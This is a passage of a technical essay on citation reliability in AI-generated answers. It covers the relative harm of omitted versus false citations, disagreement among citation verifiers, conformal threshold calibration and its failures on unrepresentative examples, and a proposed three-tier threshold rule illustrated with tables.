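The harm from missing citations is harder to see. A reader who meets an uncited claim has to find a source or accept the claim unchecked, and may never come across evidence against it. Few readers seem likely to do the extra search. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for pages without one. The study can't show that the overviews caused these differences, but the differences remained after adjustment for the user and the type of query.

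Omission was the main citation error in a test based on German law exams. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 81 public-law cases and asked for a full legal opinion on each, without a search tool. A case description contains only about four references to the law, so the models had to work out which provisions applied. Their opinions cited 14.5 provisions on average, while the sample solutions cited 52. Measured against the sample solutions, precision was 0.56 and recall 0.16.

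An average opinion thus cited about 8 provisions from the model solution and 6 that were not in it, and it left out 44. If every provision in the model solution mattered equally, making this system more conservative would be the wrong priority, because removing all 6 extra provisions would still leave the 44 missing.

However, many of these omissions are missing legal arguments rather than missing citations for arguments the model made. The average also includes some very small models. The best two of the 32 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, overlapped much more with the model solutions than the rest did.

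Zubaer and colleagues also gave seven of the AI models the full text of 91% of the provisions cited in the model solution, to test whether supplying the missing law would help. Scores for the opinions rose by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. The low recall was therefore mostly a sign that the models couldn't analyse the case.

Leaving out a relevant study is probably the worse error in a systematic review, which tries to collect every study that meets set criteria and combine the results. If an AI system suggests an irrelevant study, the reviewers spend a few minutes reading its summary and reject it. If the system leaves out a relevant trial, they may never learn that the trial exists. Suppose four trials of a drug found no serious side effects and a fifth found several. A review that missed the fifth would wrongly describe the drug as safe, even if all its citations were correct. An eager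 system suits this task because the reviewers check everything it suggests.

Leaving out a drug warning can also do more harm than giving it a poor citation. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the system estimates only a 60% chance that its source supports a warning about bleeding. A strict system that deletes claims it can't support would drop the warning, and the patient may take both drugs and bleed. If the system keeps the warning with a poor citation, the patient may lose a little time asking a pharmacist.

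The opposite claim, that the two drugs are safe together, needs a much stricter citation standard, because a false citation could persuade the patient to take a dangerous combination. The right threshold can therefore differ between two claims about the same drugs, depending on what the reader would do if they believed each one.

Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues (2025), which found that Google's AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy often lacked medical safeguards or warnings. The audit doesn't show that strict citation rules caused these omissions.

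### What decides the ratio of costs

How much worse a false citation is than a missing one depends first on how likely the reader is to check. Suppose a false citation does 1 unit of harm if the reader doesn't open it and wastes 0.2 units of time if the reader does. A reader who would have used a correct citation to confirm the claim loses 1 unit when it is left out. The table gives the average losses at different rates of checking.

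| Share of readers who check | Cost of a false citation | Cost of an omission | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.10 | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.3 to 1 |

The units are invented, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on them. False citations are much worse than omissions when few readers check, but omissions are worse when nearly all readers do, as in a systematic review. The ratios at the top are probably too high, because a correct citation can also give readers who never open it a good reason to trust the claim. If that benefit is worth 0.2 units to each of those readers, the ratio at a 10% checking rate falls to about 3 to 1.

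How often readers check citations is the best-measured part of this calculation, with rates from about 1% in ordinary searches to about 10% in experiments. These rates may not hold for readers with something at stake. Ding and colleagues found no type of question for which people checked significantly more often, but their participants had no decision that depended on the answer.

The second condition is how visible the missing citation is. If readers can see that a claim has no source, they can treat it with more caution, which reduces the harm. In Li and Aral's experiment, some participants saw answers without references but with coloured highlighting. In one version, green marked supported claims and orange marked claims with conflicting evidence. In the other, only the orange appeared. Across both versions, trust was 0.16 points lower than with the same text unmarked, and it was 0.34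 points lower with only the orange than with both colours. Leaving out all the references lowered trust by 0.09 points. An explicit warning therefore seems to get more attention than a missing link. But neither result shows whether readers notice one uncited sentence among several cited ones, which is what a conservative system usually produces.

The third condition is how easily someone can undo the harm. The appeal in *Williams v. Honl* could continue after new briefs, while the plaintiffs in *Couvrette* lost their claims for good. False references in scientific papers may also be hard to remove, because other authors can copy them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates how many have entered the scientific record by comparing the rate of references that match no known publication before and after language models came into use. In the *GhostCite* survey, 44.4% of respondents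 said they would ignore a suspicious reference or only check it privately.

Court fees and counts of false references show that some harm lasts, but not how likely a typical error is to be corrected or how much harm it does if it isn't. A developer can therefore base the checking rate on evidence, but has to guess how visible an omission will be and how much lasting harm a false or missing citation will do.

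## Checking citations against a calibrated threshold

The cost rule sets a threshold on the probability of support, but a verifier's scores may not be true probabilities. A developer can instead have people judge a sample of citations by hand, then find the score that gives the desired error rate. The quality of the verifier and the sample limits how well this works.

### Verifiers disagree about which citations are bad

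Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers over the same cited answers to questions about scientific literature. Four open models wrote the answers, using the published prompts of two research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and a plain baseline. The share of citations that failed ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest. Differences between the agents explain some of this range, but on the same outputs the strictest verifier still failed three to six times as many citations as the most lenient.

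The team tested the verifiers on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with passages that people labelled, to see which verifiers were right. The counts in the table follow from recall, the share of good citations that a verifier accepts, and specificity, the share of bad ones that it rejects.

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Good citations rejected (of 137) | Bad citations accepted (of 71) |
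|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 0.50 | 0.92 | 69 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 74 | 6 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 96 | 3 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 103 | 2 |

The strictest verifier, DeBERTa-NLI, let only two bad citations through but rejected three-quarters of the good ones. Replacing AttrScore with GPT-4o would catch 27 more bad citations and reject 60 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if a false citation is at least 2.2 times as harmful as an omission.

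The verifiers differ more in how strict they are than in how well they tell good citations from bad ones. Given a random good citation and a random bad one, AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa each score the good one higher 87% to 90% of the time. A developer can therefore use the cheapest verifier and adjust its threshold to make it more or less strict. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore, which has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card.

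They attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict verifiers rejecting good citations. This is plausible, but the SciFact results can't show how much of the rise it explains. DeBERTa rejected three-quarters of the good citations in SciFact. If it had done the same with the agents' answers, it would have failed far more than 18% of their citations, so SciFact must be much harder for it than ordinary output. Nobody labelled the agents' citations by hand.

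The verifiers also flag different citations. The reported percentages imply that, of 300 sentences from the agents, AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged only five of the same sentences. A system that deleted whatever its verifier flagged would therefore remove mostly different citations with AttrScore than with GPT-4o.

Newer models are often too strict as well. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 624 citations from one long report, after errors had been planted in about 60% of its claims. The models caught from 86% to nearly all of the planted errors, depending on the kind of error. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the 115 citations that fully supported their claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, yet their scores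 on support didn't differ reliably. Onweller and colleagues used the same kind of judge in their audit of research agents, so the support rates they found may be too low.

Identifying what is wrong with a citation is harder still for a verifier. *GANDR* (2026), which audits claims in legal answers, compared a verifier's four labels with those of two law-trained annotators. The annotators gave the same label 88.5% of the time, but the verifier matched their shared label only 45.8% of the time. It often agreed with them that a claim lacked support but disagreed about why. The annotators had given a different label to 20 of the 35 citations that the verifier labelled as miscited. These disagreements matter for any system that deletes one kind of bad citation and looks for a better source for another.

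Agreement was much higher in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), where three models matched one annotator's labels on 90% to 95% of claims. But GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that another annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

### Verify, replace, then flag

Goo and colleagues built a guard that tries to repair a bad citation before giving up on it. It takes each cited sentence through three steps:

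1. The verifier scores the claim against the passage it cites. If the score is above the threshold, the citation stays.
2. If it isn't, a program ranks the other retrieved passages and proposes the best one. The verifier checks this passage, and the guard moves the citation to it if it passes.
3. If the new passage fails too, the guard marks the sentence as unverified and leaves it in the text for a person to review.

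In one case, an answer claimed that certain attacks identify leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage said only that developers train word embeddings on potentially sensitive data. Another retrieved passage described how models leak information and named one such attack, so the guard moved the citation to that passage. In a second case, an answer claimed that a training method may need further alignment to perform best, but the cited passage only compared the method with retrieval. No other passage supported the claim either, so the guard marked the claim.

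The ranking program is BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query. On 1,375 questions about research papers, BM25 put the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice and 76% for the best language model. The model's advantage was largest in the quarter of questions where the answer and the right passage had the fewest words in common. BM25 succeeded on 30% of these and the model on 53%. A passage that denies a claim also uses much the same words as one that confirms it, so BM25 can't tell them apart and the verifier has to check each replacement.

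In the agents' real answers, most claims the guard correctly flagged had no support in any retrieved passage, so the guard had nothing to cite instead. The clinical study described earlier had more success with a second search, but its questions came from the guidelines it searched. A guard for open questions would probably need to run a new search to repair many citations.

Replacing a flagged citation can also introduce another bad one. Suppose an answer has 100 bad citations, and the guard flags 90 of them and proposes a new passage for each. If none of the new passages supports its claim and the verifier wrongly accepts one in ten, nine more bad citations reach the reader, for a total of 19 instead of 10. The guarantee that Goo and colleagues prove covers only the flagging.

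### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. To find a threshold that catches at least 90% of future unsupported citations, the developer first collects citations that people have judged unsupported, runs the verifier on them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.

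Suppose there are 19 labelled bad citations, and the 18th smallest score is 0.62. The guard then flags every citation that scores 0.62 or less. If a new bad citation comes from the same source as these 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than 0.62, so the guard has a 90% chance of catching the citation.

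For *n* labelled bad citations and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The probability that the new citation's score is at or below the *k*-th smallest is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on how good the verifier is.

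The "+ 1" matters when examples are scarce. With 25 bad citations and a target of 90%, the formula gives the 24th smallest score as the threshold, which catches 24/26, or 92%, of bad citations. A developer who went 90% of the way up the list might pick the 22nd, which catches 22/26, or 85%. Goo and colleagues measured almost exactly these two rates in a simulation, and found a negligible difference with 200 examples. With fewer than nine examples, *k* is larger than *n*, and the only way to guarantee 90% is to flag every citation.

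The 90% is an average over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn, so one particular set of 19 can give a poor threshold. If the scores are independent and have no ties, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold catches fewer than 80% of bad citations. With 200 examples, the true catch rate is usually within four percentage points of 90%.

### A high catch rate can leave low precision

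The guarantee covers the share of bad citations that the guard flags. It does not cover how many good citations the guard also flags, or what share of the citations left unflagged are good. The table shows three invented sets of 1,000 citations. In each, the guard flags 90% of the bad citations and 20% of the good ones.

| Bad citations at the start | Bad citations left | Good citations left | Precision of what remains |
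|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 720 | 98.6% |
| 500 | 50 | 400 | 88.9% |
| 800 | 80 | 160 | 66.7% |

The guard meets its guarantee in all three cases, but in the last one a third of the citations the reader sees are false. A verifier that gave random scores would also meet the guarantee, by flagging nine in ten citations regardless of quality. Precision would not change, and the reader would lose 90% of the good citations.

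Conformal methods can also guarantee a form of recall. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calibrated on supporting passages instead of bad citations. Their method returns a set of passages for each claim and guarantees that the set includes at least one supporting passage for at least 90% of the claims that have one. On VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with different revisions of Wikipedia paragraphs, it succeeded for 92% of claims. But it returned 3.3 passages per claim, and precision was only 44.5%. With a target of 95%, precision fell to 33%. With a weaker verifier, the method came close to the 90% target, at 88%, by returning about twice as many passages. It would be a poor way to choose citations unless the reader is someone, such as a reviewer, who will read all the passages.

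A developer who cares about precision would prefer to limit the share of false citations among those the system keeps. That is harder, because raising the threshold can increase that share. If a system keeps four citations and one is false, the share is 25%. If a slightly higher threshold removes one of the correct ones, the share rises to 33%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the usual conformal proof doesn't apply here because it requires an error that never rises as the threshold increases.

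Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, adapted the method to this kind of target. They worked on answers instead of citations, and their system withholds an answer if its confidence is too low. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration examples. In the experiments, which used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the price of a low error rate was high:

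| Target error rate among accepted answers | Answers accepted, conversational questions | Answers accepted, medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 34.7% |
| 15% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 20% | 64.1% | 70.5% |
| 25% | 78.6% | 76.5% |

Lin and Dong also tried simply taking the most permissive threshold that met the target on the labelled examples. With a target error rate of 15%, the error rate on new questions exceeded the target in 61% to 72% of trials. With their own method, it exceeded the target in 7% to 14%. A stricter method, which adds a safety margin for chance variation in the sample, reduced this to 1% to 3%, but its acceptance rate was about 7 percentage points lower.

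Such a margin requires many labels when the target is strict. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of accepted citations are false, a developer needs at least 59 labelled citations above the threshold, all of them correct, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If any of them is false, the developer needs more labels.

### Thresholds set on easy examples

The argument about the 20 places works only if the new bad citation is equally likely to take any of them. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It fails if the developer's examples are easier to spot than the bad citations the system produces.

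Goo and colleagues calibrated their guard on passages from the right paper that don't answer the question. These are easy to reject, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them, as intended. They then tried the same threshold on the 71 bad citations in SciFact, where the passage is on the right topic but contradicts the claim. AttrScore gave these an average score of 0.50, and the guard caught only 37% of them. Thresholds set to catch 94% and 98% of the easy examples caught 44% and 61% of the hard ones.

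Goo and colleagues point out that contradicting passages are close to a worst case, so the guard probably catches between 37% and 90% of bad citations in ordinary output. That range is too wide for a guarantee. They also report a small review burden, since the guard flagged only about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's at the threshold of 0.42, but with such an uncertain catch rate, it may have missed many bad ones.

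The guard needs a threshold of 0.83 to catch 90% of the hard examples, and at that threshold it flags about 46% of the agents' citations. If 10 in every 100 citations were bad, the guard would catch nine of them and also flag 37 good ones. Removing every flagged citation would be worthwhile only if a false citation were more than four times as harmful as omitting a good one. Marking them for review does less harm, but a person then has to check nearly half of all citations.

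Recalibration means labelling citations from the system itself and using them to set a new threshold. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations. That number seems too low, and flagged citations are the wrong sample. They exclude the bad citations that the verifier missed, which the formula also needs, so the resulting threshold would be too lenient. A random sample avoids this problem but requires more labelling. If 5% of a system's citations are bad, finding 200 bad ones means labelling about 4,000 citations.

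Other studies have found the same weakness. Jenkins and Cardei set a threshold on FEVER, another collection of claims to verify, and applied it to VitaminC. The target was to find a supporting passage for 90% of claims, but the threshold achieved only 78%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related method for filtering claims loses its guarantee when the questions change or when the sources include plausible but irrelevant text. Search engines retrieve a lot of such text, so a developer should expect to recalibrate whenever the search component, the model or the typical question changes.

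### Filtering claims instead of citations

A conformal filter can also delete the unsupported claims themselves. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on answers that took up to three rounds of searching, each building on the last. Their program splits an answer into single claims, scores each by how closely a retrieved document matches both the question and the claim, and deletes those that score below a threshold.

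The guarantee applies to whole answers, so a target of 90% means that at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no unsupported claims. To set the threshold, the program takes 30 labelled answers and finds, for each one, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim has support. It then applies the same formula as before, which picks the 28th smallest of these 30 values.

Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of claims that survived at a given target, followed by the percentage of answers that kept at least one claim.

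| Model and questions | 80% | 85% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 68 / 89 | 47 / 77 | 32 / 61 | 20 / 43 | 8 / 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 83 / 93 | 53 / 76 | 41 / 67 | 30 / 56 | 15 / 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63 / 81 | 48 / 70 | 41 / 63 | 34 / 58 | 28 / 51 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 53 / 80 | 38 / 66 | 28 / 52 | 16 / 32 | 5 / 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 45 / 65 | 30 / 46 | 20 / 32 | 12 / 21 | 4 / 10 |
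| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 81 / 93 | 69 / 85 | 60 / 78 | 50 / 70 | 31 / 48 |

With a 95% target, the filter raised the share of answers free of unsupported claims from between 56% and 76% to between 96% and 97%. But an empty answer counts as free of unsupported claims, and at that target at least half of the answers were empty in almost every case. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were free of unsupported claims, but only 10% had any content left. Of the answers with content, 72% were fully supported.

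For that model and dataset, raising the target from 80% to 95% lowered the share of surviving claims with support from 87% to 82%, so the filter lost both precision and recall. The likely reason is that the score measures only whether a document is on the same topic as the claim. Once the off-topic claims are gone, the score can't separate claims that are true to the source from those that aren't. On TriviaQA the score worked better, and the share of the same model's surviving claims with support rose from 90% to 97%.

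The losses at 95% may also be larger than necessary. With 30 labelled answers, the formula picks the largest of the 30 values, so a single answer sets the threshold for all the others. A larger sample would make the threshold less extreme. Rehman and Yeh had only 60 questions per dataset, half for setting the threshold and half for testing, and relied on a language model for the labels.

The filter removes much more information than Goo and colleagues' guard does. It deletes every claim with a low score, including true ones, whereas the guard keeps a doubtful claim and adds a warning, so the reader can still look for a source. The filter's guarantee is also stricter, since one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer with twenty supported ones. That makes sense if a single error would discredit the whole answer. If each error does separate harm, deciding claim by claim is simpler.

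### A rule with three tiers

The cost rule says that strictness should depend on the claim. A developer could apply it by sorting claims into three tiers, according to how much worse a false citation would be than an omission:

| Tier | Cost ratio | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | A film's release year |
| Ordinary | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | A company's revenue |
| High stakes | 19 to 1 | 0.95 | A drug dose |

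The system cites a source if the probability that it supports the claim is above the claim's threshold. Otherwise, the system searches again and applies the threshold to the best source found so far. If that source is also below the threshold, the system keeps the claim without a citation and visibly marks that it found no adequate source.

Take an answer with six claims. The probabilities are invented.

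| Claim | Threshold | First source | After a second search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film's release year | 0.5 | 0.65 | – | Cited |
| Director's birthplace | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Cited to the new source |
| Company's revenue | 0.8 | 0.85 | – | Cited |
| Reason revenue fell | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Marked as unsourced |
| Drug dose | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Cited to the new source |
| Two drugs are safe together | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Marked as unsourced |

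If each omission adds a loss of 1 in every tier, the expected loss is 3.37. A system with a single threshold of 0.8 and the same second search would cite the revenue and both drug claims from the first sources it found. It would leave the other three claims uncited if the second search found no better source for the release year. Its expected loss is 7.35, mostly from the two drug claims.

Yet the single threshold gives three citations with an expected precision of 87%, while the tiered rule gives four at 79%. The tiered rule allows more errors about films to avoid errors about drugs, but precision counts all false citations equally, so it doesn't distinguish between these errors.

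The thresholds come from theory. The studies in this section don't test this rule as a whole, but there is some evidence for several of its parts.

The thresholds apply to the least certain citation the system keeps, but a developer can easily mistake them for limits on the average error. Among the ten claims used earlier to illustrate the theory, the first eight have an average probability of 0.82, so a system that only had to keep false citations below 20% would cite all eight, including one with a probability of 0.55. With a cost ratio of 4 to 1, it would do better to cite only the five claims above 0.8. To turn scores into probabilities, the developer should therefore look at labelled citations with similar scores and find the score at which about 80% of them have support. This is difficult in the strictest tier. If 95 of 100 labelled citations near a given score have support, the true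 share could easily be anywhere from 91% to 99%, which corresponds to cost ratios from about 10 to 1 up to 99 to 1.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each type of information that a model extracts from drug labels and radiology reports, and sends everything below it to a person. As written, its rule is the shortcut that Lin and Dong found unreliable, with no margin for an unrepresentative sample. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds within each group of claims. On FEVER, where Jenkins and Cardei had missed their 90% coverage target, separate thresholds raised coverage from 83.3% to 86.9%. But shuffling the examples before dividing them into calibration and test sets gave 88.6% with a single threshold, so the original split may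 have caused much of the problem. All these groups reflect the type or topic of the item. Grouping items by the severity of an error would require a labelled sample for each group, which triples the work for three tiers.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) provides the closest test of the second search, using a system that judges whether answers are correct. A model first judges an answer from memory. If it isn't confident enough, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. The system accepted substantially more verdicts than versions that used only memory or only search, while keeping errors within the target. With a target error rate of 20%, one of the judges could settle about 45% of trivia answers without searching.

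The second search needs its own calibration, because a system that checks more sources has more chances to accept a bad one. If a bad passage has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold, the best of five independent bad passages has a 41% chance. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in models that describe images. When a model was uncertain whether an object was present, it zoomed in on parts of the picture and took the highest score. With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 trials. When the researchers set the threshold using the scores after zooming, the error rate never exceeded a target of 10%. In a test on the models' own captions, with the error rate guaranteed at 10%, the second look still raised the share of claims the system could assert from 24% to 34%. For citations, the threshold therefore needs to be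 set using labelled examples that have already been through both searches.

The three thresholds are right only if readers recognise an uncited claim as uncited, which is the purpose of the visible mark. Li and Aral's experiment with coloured highlighting gives this some support, but they didn't test an answer with one marked sentence and otherwise normal citations. If a system marked half of its sentences, as the recalibrated guard would, readers might learn to ignore the marks.

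Assigning the tier may be the weakest step, because the harm from an error depends on what the reader will do with the claim. A drug dose is high-stakes for a patient and much less so for a novelist checking a detail. Underrating the stakes can also add more expected loss than overrating them. Suppose a citation has a 0.85 probability of support. If the true ratio of the loss from a wrong citation to the loss from a missing one is 19 to 1, a system that treats the claim as ordinary and cites it has an expected loss of 2.85, which is 2.0 more than if it left the claim uncited. If the true ratio is 4 to 1, a system that treats the claim as high-stakes and leaves it uncited has an expected loss of 0.85, which is 0.25 more than if it cited it. A system that can't tell which of the two tiers applies should therefore use the stricter one for this citation unless it is at least 89% sure that the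 claim is ordinary.
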